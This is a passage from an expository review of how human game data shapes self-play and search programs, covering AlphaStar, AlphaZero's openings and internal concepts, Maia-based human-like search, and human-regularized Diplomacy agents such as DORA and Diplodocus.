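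In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crazyhouse*, Czech (2019) saw human habits fade in a program that played Crazyhouse, a chess variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. Czech trained a network on human games, had it play about a million games against itself and tracked 42 openings. The two that people played most, both forms of the Italian Game, rapidly lost popularity, mainly because White won overwhelmingly often from them. The Sicilian Defence was surprisingly popular, perhaps because the network had learned little about it from the human games. By the end, the program was about 370 Elo points stronger than the network trained only on human games.

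Czech did not train a second network from scratch, so it is unclear whether such a network would have settled on the same openings. Some of the odder openings were also side effects of how he randomised early moves. Still, a program that starts from human games can evidently abandon the most popular human openings within a few weeks of training.

### AlphaStar kept its human data

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, without seeing everything the opponent does. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for it, chooses among roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of steps. In 2019 it was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

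In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues used human data throughout training. They first trained a policy to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games, and every agent started as a copy of such a policy. During RL, they gave the agents a KL penalty for departing from it. At random times, they also gave the main agents extra reward for following statistics from human games, such as the first twenty buildings and units a player made. They periodically reset some of the practice opponents to copies of the imitation policy, which brought human play back into training.

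The team ran shorter experiments on one map, with one of the game's three races, to see how much each use of human data contributed.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Human start, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategy statistics added | 1,540 |

On the same scale, the game's built-in Very Easy opponent scored 418 and its Elite opponent 603, so the agent without human data was far weaker than the easiest opponent on the list. Staying close to human play made the program stronger in this experiment. RL added 464 points to the imitator when the penalty kept it near human play, but only 84 without the penalty.

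Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exploration. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it starts building aircraft, because it can't yet use them, and random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of precise steps needed to make them effective. A tree search has the same problem on a much smaller scale when a plan needs several unlikely moves. Human games contain air strategies that already work, and the penalty keeps an agent from losing them before it learns to win with them.

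The experiments do not prove that StarCraft cannot be learned from scratch. They stopped at ten billion steps, which takes a little over two days at the training speed the team reports, while the full program trained for 44 days. The test opponents also came from training that had started with human data, and the team had instructed some of them to follow particular strategies. An agent that had learned a very different way of playing would still have been tested against opponents whose play derived from human games.

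Some evidence suggests that human data limited AlphaStar's final play, as well as what it tried. Its interface allowed a few actions that people find hard, such as selecting any set of units at once. Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent did not seem to exploit these abilities "because of the human prior". Their claim rests partly on the judgement of Dario Wünsch, a professional player and co-author, who said that AlphaStar's control did not feel superhuman. The team did not test the explanation by removing the prior.

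### Later experiments with a fairer match

*IRumAI* (2026) comes closer to the experiment missing for AlphaGo. It trained one agent for the card game Indian Rummy from a policy that imitated example play and another from scratch, keeping everything else the same. By update 7,000 of 10,000, the two performed about equally well. The study ran each version once, against opponents that shared much the same simple strategy, so this is modest evidence that the advantage of starting from imitation can disappear.

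In Pokémon it had not disappeared by the end of training. Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VGC-Bench*, studied the official tournament format, in which each side has two creatures in play and both players choose their actions at the same time. They trained agents with three kinds of self-play, which differed in how an agent's past versions served as opponents. They ran each method from scratch and from an imitator of human players, with the same number of practice steps, for sets of 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams. The agent with the human start had the higher rating in all twelve pairs. Its average advantage was 48 Elo points with one team and between 114 and 123 with more. (The comparison leaves out the cost of training the imitator and the human games it needed.)

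Imitation alone did worse here than every agent trained from scratch, unlike in AlphaStar's experiments. Human data therefore helped most as a starting point for practice.

The one-team results also suggest that the starting point changed how the agents played. With fictitious play, in which an agent trains against a uniform mix of its past versions, the human-started agent had a higher overall rating than the agent trained from scratch but lost to it 83 games to 17. Against a simple program that always uses its most powerful attack, the human-started agent won 94 games in 100, while the agent trained from scratch won 52. These results are hard to explain unless the two agents had different strengths and weaknesses. However, two runs from the same starting point might also differ this much, so the human data may not be the whole cause.

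More recent Pokémon work still starts from human games. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) first imitates public game records and then trains by self-play with search. Its developers found that self-play seldom reaches lopsided or unusual positions, so they create some by editing battles in progress and playing them out. Self-play, like human data, can therefore narrow a program's experience.

Researchers can also use human data to help exploration without starting from a human policy. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) proposes starting some practice games from positions recorded in play by people or scripted programs. The recorded players need basic skills such as moving and aiming, but their strategy can be poor. The agent sees useful positions and must work out for itself what to do in them. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play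 and a pinch of human data* (2026), which deals with driving, instead uses human data to shape the policy. The policy starts from scratch, but a KL penalty pulls it towards an imitator of human drivers throughout training. If the method works, a policy can acquire human habits without having started from them.

### Which games wash out the starting point

Starting from human games seems to matter least in games where random play already produces useful feedback. Every finished game of Go has a winner, and in self-play the opponent is always about as good as the learner. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this as a natural curriculum from easy examples to hard ones. In StarCraft, a player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings, which random players are unlikely to do, so they have much less to learn from.

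After AlphaGo Zero appeared, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that the approach would not work in areas that lack a clear objective, such as robotics and natural language. But human data made a very large difference even in StarCraft, which has a clear objective, because a clear objective is little help to a program that almost never achieves it.

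Starting from human games saves less computation as self-play becomes more efficient. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) reduced the computation needed to learn Go from scratch by a factor of about 50 compared with similar methods. His program, KataGo, surpassed the final version of an earlier self-taught program after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, while the earlier program had needed thousands. More efficient self-play may also shrink the advantage of a human start in games like StarCraft.

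In Go, every position has a best achievable result, so training has the same target from any start. The effect of the starting point is harder to predict in games like Pokémon and StarCraft, where strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. Vinyals and colleagues counted around three million such cycles among their trained agents. In such games, the starting point may affect which strategies an agent learns to beat and which it stays weak against, even after its overall rating has caught up.

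These comparisons between human-started and self-taught programs mostly measured who won. None measured how often two equally strong programs chose the same move. Even in Go, the two kinds of program might keep preferring different corner sequences as long as the sequences were about equally good.

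## How closely did self-taught chess come to resemble human chess?

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 without seeing any human games, so any similarity between its play and people's must come from chess itself or from chance. This makes AlphaZero a useful control for programs that started from human games.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started AlphaZero from random weights and had it play 44 million games against itself, which took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. Beyond the rules, they built in only a few details, such as using the typical number of legal moves to set the amount of random exploration and declaring very long games drawn. AlphaZero had no opening book and no built-in piece values, such as a queen being worth more than a pawn.

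### Openings it found again

Silver and colleagues looked at the twelve openings that each appeared more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. AlphaZero found all twelve during self-play and played each frequently.

Finding human openings in AlphaZero's self-play games would mean little by itself, because self-play includes random exploration and almost any short sequence could occur somewhere in 44 million games. Frequent use of those openings is harder to attribute to chance. The Ruy Lopez, one of the main human openings, takes five moves, counting both sides. A player who picked legal moves at random would play those five in order about once in nine million games, or about five times in all of AlphaZero's training.

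The paper also prints ten of AlphaZero's games against the chess engine Stockfish. As White, AlphaZero opened with the queen's pawn six times and the king's knight twice, both standard choices. As Black, it faced the Ruy Lopez twice and both times chose the Berlin defence, which was fashionable among grandmasters.

### Human concepts inside the network

Two players can make the same move for different reasons, so McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked inside AlphaZero's network for concepts that people use. Their team for *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* included Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007. They retrained AlphaZero several times, for a million steps each, and saved copies of the network during training.

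The team defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. A simple one gives 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. A more complicated one is Stockfish's score for how freely each side's pieces can move. The team took many concepts from the part of Stockfish that evaluates positions and wrote 116 more.

AlphaZero's network processes a position in twenty layers, and each layer turns it into 16,384 numbers, called activations. A linear probe tries to recover the concept from one layer's activations z by a weighted sum,

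estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b.

McGrath and colleagues fitted the probe's weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty for large weights so that the probe relied on few activations. They left the network unchanged and tested the probe on new positions. For concepts with a range of values, the score is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

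The probe is only a weighted sum, which is too simple to work out a complicated concept from the raw board. If it succeeds on a trained network but fails on the raw board and on an untrained network, the trained network has probably learned to compute something close to the concept. This happened with many concepts. For Stockfish's overall evaluation, the probe's r² was low early in training, but after 64,000 steps it exceeded 0.75 by the tenth layer. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move.

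The probes recovered other concepts poorly. They never recovered some facts about pawns, possibly because they used a limited number of activations. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's scores for threats and for material (the pieces each side has left) at first became easier to recover, then became harder to recover in the later layers. AlphaZero may have come to evaluate threats and material differently from Stockfish, or its later layers may store this information in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

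Even a successful probe shows only a correlation. The network may represent something that usually accompanies the human concept, and it may not use the concept to choose moves. The team's study of piece values is more direct because it uses AlphaZero's value function, which estimates who is winning. The team predicted the function's output using only the difference between the two sides in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The weights show how much each piece is worth to AlphaZero on average. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights had come close to the values in beginners' books, where a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

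People arrived at those piece values through centuries of play, and AlphaZero arrived at similar ones through its own games, probably because a queen helps win games more than a rook does, whoever is playing. This is the clearest case of the task alone producing a familiar result.

AlphaZero also learned some things in the same order as human beginners, who learn to count pieces before they learn to judge an attack on the king. It learned the importance of material mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and king safety and mobility gained most of their influence after that. Kramnik described much the same sequence from sample games between successive versions, before he saw these measurements. However, AlphaGo Zero learned about ladders surprisingly late, so self-taught programs do not always follow the human order.

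### Opposite paths through the opening

To compare opening habits, McGrath and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a player varies their moves and zero when they always play the same one. For moves with probabilities p, the entropy in bits is −Σ p · log₂ p. Raising 2 to this power gives the number of equally likely moves with the same entropy.

| First move of the game | Entropy in bits | Same as this many equally likely moves |
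|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, three runs | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 |
| Recorded human games, 1400 to 1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero began with all twenty legal first moves equally likely and narrowed them down, while human players' first moves became more varied over time. In the oldest records, almost everyone pushes the king's pawn two squares.

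It is easy to read too much into this contrast. An untrained network starts at maximum entropy, so AlphaZero's could only fall. The human figure for 1400 to 1800 comes from just 135 games. In a revised version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) say the reason for the difference is unclear. They point out that the human records pool many fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's history follows one player from its first random moves. AlphaZero's final figures also describe its prior before any search, and it learned that prior from quick games with added randomness. The moves it would choose in a serious game are probably less varied.

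Entropy also doesn't measure which moves a player prefers. If one player always opens with the same move and another always opens with a different one, both have an entropy of zero. AlphaZero's replies to the king's pawn opening are a better test of resemblance. People have long relied mainly on four replies: the Sicilian, the French, the Caro-Kann and pushing their own king's pawn two squares. Before training, AlphaZero gave these four of the twenty legal replies a combined probability of 20%. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, their share rose to about 80%.

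### Four runs of the same program

The Ruy Lopez shows how much AlphaZero's opening preferences depend on chance. In this opening, after both sides have advanced the king's pawn and brought out a knight, White moves a bishop to attack Black's knight. Black's two main replies are the Berlin defence (3...Nf6), which brings out the other knight, and 3...a6, which pushes a pawn to challenge the bishop. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times, changing only the random starting point, and recorded the prior for Black's reply.

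| Training run | Berlin defence, 3...Nf6 | 3...a6 | The two main replies together | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 94.7% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 94.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 93.5% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 93.5% | 1.3% |

All four runs gave about 94% of the probability to the two replies that people consider best, so this preference seems to come from the game itself. Two runs strongly preferred the Berlin and the other two strongly preferred 3...a6, a difference due only to chance. McGrath and colleagues took the split as support for the human view that neither reply is clearly better.

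Each run strongly preferred one move even though the moves are about equally good, probably because self-play reinforces small early differences. Once a move has a slightly higher prior, the search visits it more and the program plays more games with it. The program then gets better at the positions that follow, which makes the move look better still. McGrath and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that the preference forms early and quickly.

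The split makes the effect of human data harder to measure. In this position, run 2 has a KL divergence of about 2.5 nats from run 1, though neither run was trained on human games. If a researcher trained one program on human games and another from scratch, and the two answered the Ruy Lopez differently, the difference could easily be due to chance. To attribute it to the human data, the researcher would need several runs of each kind, and the two groups would have to differ more than runs within a group do.

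Human preferences between equal moves may also be accidental. For many years players considered the Berlin slightly worse than 3...a6, until Kramnik championed it at the top level and others worked out how to play it well. An AlphaZero that prefers the Berlin looks normal now but would have seemed a little unorthodox to earlier grandmasters.

### What a resemblance can prove

Matching human play is evidence that a program learned from human data only to the extent that a program without that data would be less likely to match. In Go, the imitator described earlier matched professionals' moves only about 1.1 times as often as the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, so a single matching move is almost no evidence that a program learned from people.

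A match between a program's move and human habit is much stronger evidence of human influence when the program would be less likely to choose that move without human data. The best places to look are therefore positions where people habitually play a weak move, or where they have settled on one of several equally good moves. If several runs of a program started from human data all chose 3...a6, while self-taught runs kept splitting evenly between 3...a6 and its alternatives, human data would be the likely cause.

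AlphaZero is a limited guide to other planners. It shows that a task can produce familiar strategies without human data, but when a program did learn from people, some of its strategies may still come from them. Bad moves in chess also have clear and quick consequences, which pushes all strong players toward similar play. There is less reason to expect a self-taught planner to find the solutions people use when a task has many good solutions that are very different from each other.

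### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero also plays moves that strong players find unnatural. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether the best human players could learn the ideas behind such moves.

The team began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. In each position, the search had selected one line of play and rejected others. The team looked for a direction in the network's activations, described by as few numbers as possible, along which the selected line scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. For ideas about avoiding something, they reversed the comparison. Each direction was a candidate concept, found without human labels.

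Next they kept only the concepts that could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped concepts that they could reconstruct as well from the network's activations on grandmaster games as from its activations on AlphaZero's own games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

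Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names them as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts.

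| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Of the thirteen concepts, scores went up on eight, stayed the same on three and went down on two.

One puzzle shows that a strange move can have an explanation people understand. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, where Black can attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. This seemingly pointless detour leaves Black's pawn on a square where it weakens the king's defences. In one line of the search, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop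 move "clever".

The study is too small to show how much of AlphaZero's play people could learn. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other positions, so some of the gain may come from luck or easier puzzles. Schut and colleagues note that the first round may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think players this experienced do that anyway. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Because the team kept only concepts that another network could learn, the results reveal little about the concepts it discarded. Many of those may have been ideas people already knew or patterns that applied to a single position, but some may have been beyond human players.

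The grandmasters also did not always use the ideas they had learned. In the second round, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that they fell back on strategies they knew better. In terms of the search described earlier, they considered the unfamiliar move but gave it too low a value.

Some of AlphaZero's unusual play may come from the conditions it plays under more than from a way of thinking foreign to humans. Schut and colleagues suggest that people often simplify a winning position because they have limited time and energy, or complicate a drawn one hoping their opponent will make a mistake. AlphaZero trained against itself and wasn't rewarded for winning faster, so it will readily choose a slow plan on the other side of the board. A person who understands such a plan can still have good reasons, such as limited time, not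 to play it.

### Human play moved too

In Go, people changed their play after strong programs appeared. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first sixty moves of a game. They used the self-taught program KataGo to estimate how much each move lowered the player's winning chances compared with KataGo's own choice. By this measure, professional play improved little for 66 years, then began to improve sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other strong programs followed.

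Shin and colleagues measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in their records of earlier games. This move should come later as the records grow, and for decades it did. After 2016, professionals suddenly began leaving known sequences sooner.

Novel moves also became better. Before strong Go programs appeared, novel moves lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Once the programs appeared, the gap shrank to about 0.1 points, even though other moves had improved too.

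Several checks suggest that professionals did more than memorise the programs' moves. Moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved, as did moves made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's recommendations. Moves after the twentieth improved too, and by then 99% of games had left all known sequences. The team also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the older records. If professionals had simply been copying those games, the measured rise in novelty would have shrunk, but it hardly changed.

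The study compares periods, so it cannot prove that the programs caused the change, though the timing makes it likely. The grading is also somewhat circular, because the players have been learning from Go programs and another Go program, KataGo, grades their moves. A move in the style of such programs may get a good grade partly because it resembles KataGo's own play.

These findings mean that how familiar a Go program's moves look depends on which human games they are compared with. A model trained on human games from 2010 would give many moves different probabilities from one trained on games from 2020. If a self-taught program looks more human by the later model, the reason may be that people have learned from programs like it. The chess entropies above avoid this problem because the human games in that comparison were played before AlphaZero existed. But a Go program that starts from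 recent human games may inherit ideas that self-taught programs found first, and its agreement with those programs would then be weak evidence that it has moved away from its human data.

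## Can search and self-play be held close to human play on purpose?

Some designers want a program to stay near human play. A chess coach needs to know which mistakes a pupil is likely to make, and a self-driving car has to fit in with the habits of other drivers. Imitation learning is the obvious method, but in games that reward planning it tends to produce players weaker than the people they imitate. Jacob and colleagues tried to fix this by adding search, with a penalty for straying from human play.

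The chess experiments started from Maia, a set of networks that each predict the moves of players at a given rating on the website Lichess. Each network learned from roughly ten million games and plays without search. The strongest, Maia1900, imitates experienced amateurs rated 1900 to 1999 but plays hundreds of Elo points below them.

### Fifty simulations on top of an imitator

Jacob and colleagues put the Maia networks inside the tree search described earlier. They used a network's policy as the prior and its prediction of the game's result as the value function, so both were learned from human games. Because this kind of search acts like a KL penalty for leaving its prior, a larger c pulls it more strongly towards human play.

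The team allowed only 50 simulations per move and counted how often the search's first choice matched the human's move. They ran the same test in Go with a network that imitates professionals. They also had each search play against its own network without search, counting a draw as half a win.

| Setting | Chess: match with 1900-rated players | Chess: score against the raw network | Go: match with professionals | Go: score against the raw network |
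|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | (50%) | 57.8% | (50%) |
| c = 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Weakening the pull made the programs both stronger and more human-like until c reached 2. At c = 1, they won over 90% of the points and still predicted human moves better than the raw networks did without search. At c = 0.5, they were stronger still but predicted human moves worse than the raw networks. By the usual Elo formula, the chess program gained about 350 Elo points at c = 2 and about 490 at c = 0.5, so it was roughly 140 points weaker at its most human-like setting than at c = 0.5.

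The gains in accuracy are small, at about one percentage point, but the standard error is only about 0.1. These small gains come with a large increase in strength, probably because the search often chooses the same move as the network and changes it mainly where the network is about to blunder. Avoiding a few blunders wins a lot of games.

### Why a little search helps and a lot hurts

People look ahead when they play. A network without search may choose a move that people often play in similar positions, even though here it loses a piece two moves later. A good amateur would often have noticed this, so a short search that catches the mistake also brings the program's choice closer to the human's.

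If this is right, search should help most in predicting people who calculate more. The best setting added 0.2 points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. For the 1900 group, the gain was also larger in slower games. Search added 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with fifteen minutes per player plus fifteen seconds per move, though the 2.2 figure has a standard error of more than half a point.

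We can work out the harm from a weak pull using the penalty formula. Suppose people choose move A 60% of the time and move B 40% of the time. With 50 simulations and c = 10, the search prefers B only if B's winning chances are about 29 percentage points higher. The required gap falls to about 6 points at c = 2 and about 1.4 at c = 0.5. An experienced amateur can often see a six-point difference, but hardly anyone can see a 1.4-point one, and the value function may not estimate it correctly either. With a weak pull, the search therefore keeps departing from human habits over differences that people don't act on.

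Searching for longer also weakens the pull towards human play. By the same formula, the pull is about as weak with 800 simulations at c = 2 as with 50 simulations at c = 0.5. Jacob and colleagues did not vary the number of simulations, but earlier researchers had run Maia with a standard engine's search settings and found that it predicted people much worse. KataGo, which learned Go without human data, is an extreme case. Three of its networks matched professionals' moves in only about 35% to 43% of positions.

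### Mixing in a self-taught program

A search on top of a human network depends on that network for its ideas. If the network learned from amateurs, it gives difficult moves such low probabilities that a short search rarely tries them. Ogawa (2026), in *Data-Efficient Human-Like Policies at the Group and Individual Levels*, got around this by blending a human-imitating policy p with the policy q of a self-taught program. Each move gets a probability proportional to

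p(a)^α · q(a)^(1−α),

where α is the weight on the human policy. This blend is also the policy π that makes α · D(π ‖ p) + (1−α) · D(π ‖ q) as small as possible, so it amounts to a compromise between two KL penalties.

For the human half of the blend, Ogawa trained networks called Maia-S on about 1% as many games as each original Maia network used. A wider version pooled games from players of many ratings. In Go, blending the wider version with KataGo raised its agreement with strong amateurs' (6-dan) moves by 6.0 points, while the kind of search Jacob and colleagues used raised it by 0.8. For weaker players (3-kyu), blending added 0.9 points and search added nothing. Blending also helped the original Maia networks, by 0.2 points for players rated 1100 and 1.1 for those rated 1900.

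A program that never saw a human game can improve predictions of human moves when its policy is blended with a human one. The blend works because a move needs a fair probability from both policies to rank first. It therefore lowers the ranking of blunders that the human policy favors and of strong moves that the self-taught policy favors but no amateur would consider. The best weight on the human policy was about 0.85 for the weaker Go players and 0.54 for the stronger ones. Stronger players find more of the good moves, so the self-taught policy is more useful for predicting their play.

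Newer versions of Maia use one network for all ratings. *Otter* (2026), which adds a player's recent moves and remaining time to the model, reports that Maia-2 was nearly two percentage points more accurate than the original. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) took sixteen candidate moves from Maia-3, the latest version, evaluated them with Stockfish, and trained a small network to adjust their probabilities. For blitz players rated above 3000, this raised the share of human moves predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1%. Even at this level, Maia-3's sixteen candidates included the human's move in 99.7% of positions, so a human-like shortlist excludes almost none of the best players' moves.

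Carlson's gains in log-likelihood were below 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800 and rose to 22% for those above 3000. Stockfish had analysed few of the weaker group's positions, so the low figures do not show that calculation matters less to those players. Carlson removed accounts marked as bots or flagged for breaking the site's rules, which had supplied at least three quarters of the positions above 3000. Any cheats who remained would make Stockfish look better at predicting people. Still, 91% of the 105 players in the group above 3000 became easier to predict individually.

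### When everyone moves at once

In the board game Diplomacy, unlike in chess, a good order can fail because another player expected something else. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, writing their orders in secret and revealing them together. Taking a defended place usually requires support from a second unit, often another player's, and a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. In the "no-press" version the players cannot talk, so they must rely on shared habits. Under the scoring system researchers use, seven equally good players average 14.3% each.

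Ordinary tree search does not work when players move simultaneously. Jacob and colleagues therefore built a method called piKL-hedge. On each turn, the program draws up to 30 likely sets of orders for every player from a network that imitates humans. It then simulates the turn hundreds of times. After each round it updates Q(a), the average score that option a would have earned against the orders the others chose, and gives the option a probability proportional to

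exp( ( Q(a) + λ · ln p(a) ) / ( κ + λ ) ),

where p(a) is the option's probability under the human policy, λ is the strength of the penalty, and κ shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. In the end the probabilities are close to p(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the same form as for the KL penalty in the first chess example, with human play as the reference policy. The simulation applies the penalty to all seven players, so the program also expects the others to play somewhat like people.

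The next table shows how one such program scored against six copies of the human imitator. The last column gives the extra score an option needs, under the formula, to become as likely as one that people choose 10,000 times as often.

| Penalty strength λ | Average score | Extra score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 92 points |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 9.2 points |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 0.9 points |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 0.09 points |
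| None | 46.5% | 0 |

At λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as the imitator did and scored well above the 14.3% expected of a player as strong as its opponents. Unlike in chess and Go, search did not clearly improve the predictions. A weak penalty (λ = 0.001) gave the highest score, and the program predicted people better than with no penalty. Against a mixed group of programs, the weakly penalised search had a smaller lead over unpenalised search, 32.9% to 31.3%.

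The program without a penalty also chose from the human network's shortlist, yet it was much worse than the imitator at predicting human orders. The shortlist alone did not keep its final choices close to human play. A player can choose the least human option on the list every time, and over a long game these choices add up to a very unusual strategy.

Jacob and colleagues proved that the program's average policy ends up no more than D/λ nats from the human policy, where D is the largest possible reward. With scores between 0 and 1, the limit at λ = 0.1 is 10 nats, so the program could always choose an option that people choose once in 22,000 times. At λ = 0.001 the limit is 1,000 nats, which excludes almost nothing. The experiments are much better evidence of closeness than the theorem.

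### Self-play drifts away from human conventions

DORA was the first program to learn no-press Diplomacy without human data. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) first tested the method on a two-player version of the game, which has no alliances. DORA played 26 games against top human players and averaged 78% after an adjustment for luck.

In the seven-player game, one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program based on human data, scored 11.0%, somewhat less than the 14.3% expected of an equal player. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. DORA also did poorly against copies of itself trained from a different random start. A single copy from one run scored 7.5% among six from the other, and 3.2% when the runs were swapped. Each run seems to have settled on conventions that worked only among players who shared them. Separate AlphaZero runs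 similarly settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez, though in chess this made little difference to the result.

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained two agents that started from human games. Each had one network that proposed orders and another that evaluated positions. In HumanDNVI, self-play updated both networks, and the updated proposer supplied the options in later practice games. In HumanDNVI-NPU, the original proposer, trained on human games, supplied the options throughout training. The agent also trained a new proposer but used it only in test games.

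| Score of one agent against six SearchBots | 50,000 updates | 100,000 updates | 300,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human start, proposer updated | not reported | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| Human start, proposer frozen in practice | 36.3% | 34.3% | 28.4% |

After the same amount of training, the agent with the frozen proposer did much better against human-like opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that using the trained proposer in practice games lets training "too-easily diverge" from human-compatible play. But freezing the proposer only slowed the drift, since the agent's score still fell by about eight points with longer training. Practice games continued to change the value function, so the agent could learn to prefer the less human of the proposed options.

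The most successful agent used the human proposer in training and its own proposer in test games. Using the human proposer in test games as well lowered the best score from 36.3% to 25.7%. After training, the agent was not especially human-like. Jacob and colleagues found that a version of it predicted 37.8% of human orders, compared with 29.1% for DORA, and described both results as poor.

### Diplodocus keeps the penalty during training

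In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) kept a KL penalty towards a fixed human policy in every practice game. They trained two versions of the agent, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, with different penalty strengths.

Diplodocus also uses several penalty strengths. Some people play by habit and others calculate, so in each round the simulation draws every player's λ at random from 0.0001 to 0.1. Diplodocus chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01. By the table above, a value of 0.0001 hardly restricts its choice. The human policy influences Diplodocus mostly through its predictions of the other players' orders and through the value function it learned in games with them.

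This was enough to keep Diplodocus-High's policy from drifting. It continued to predict human orders well throughout training, while DORA and the human-started agent without a penalty became worse at it. In games among a mixed group of programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, a retrained agent with a frozen proposer scored 20%, and DORA scored 13%.

The team then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew a program was playing but not which player it was. Four programs played 50 games each. Among the 43 players with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo rating and Diplodocus-Low third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. BRBot, which had trained to beat human imitators, ranked sixth with 23%, and DORA ranked 32nd with 13%. The Diplodocus scores have a standard error of four points, and Bakhtin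 and colleagues say the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or clearly better than BRBot.

Three expert players also judged anonymised games. Each picked one of the two Diplodocus agents as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like as an ally. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", but another called it "very weak". The third thought it very human-like but noted that it made some moves that were stronger than a person's and unexpected from one. This expert also thought DORA tended to annoy players by attacking too many of them at once.

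### When closeness to people pays

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, playing like people has little value once a program can find good moves by itself. It can still help a program learn, as it did for AlphaStar, or make it a more useful training partner. Jacob and colleagues proved a limit on how exploitable the penalty can make a program in such games when both sides use piKL-hedge. An opponent can gain at most λ times ln(1/p), where p is the human probability of the least likely option. If that probability is 1 in 10,000 and scores run from 0 to 1, the limit is about 0.9 percentage points at λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.1 it is 92 points, so the theorem doesn't rule out a program that stays human-like and loses badly.

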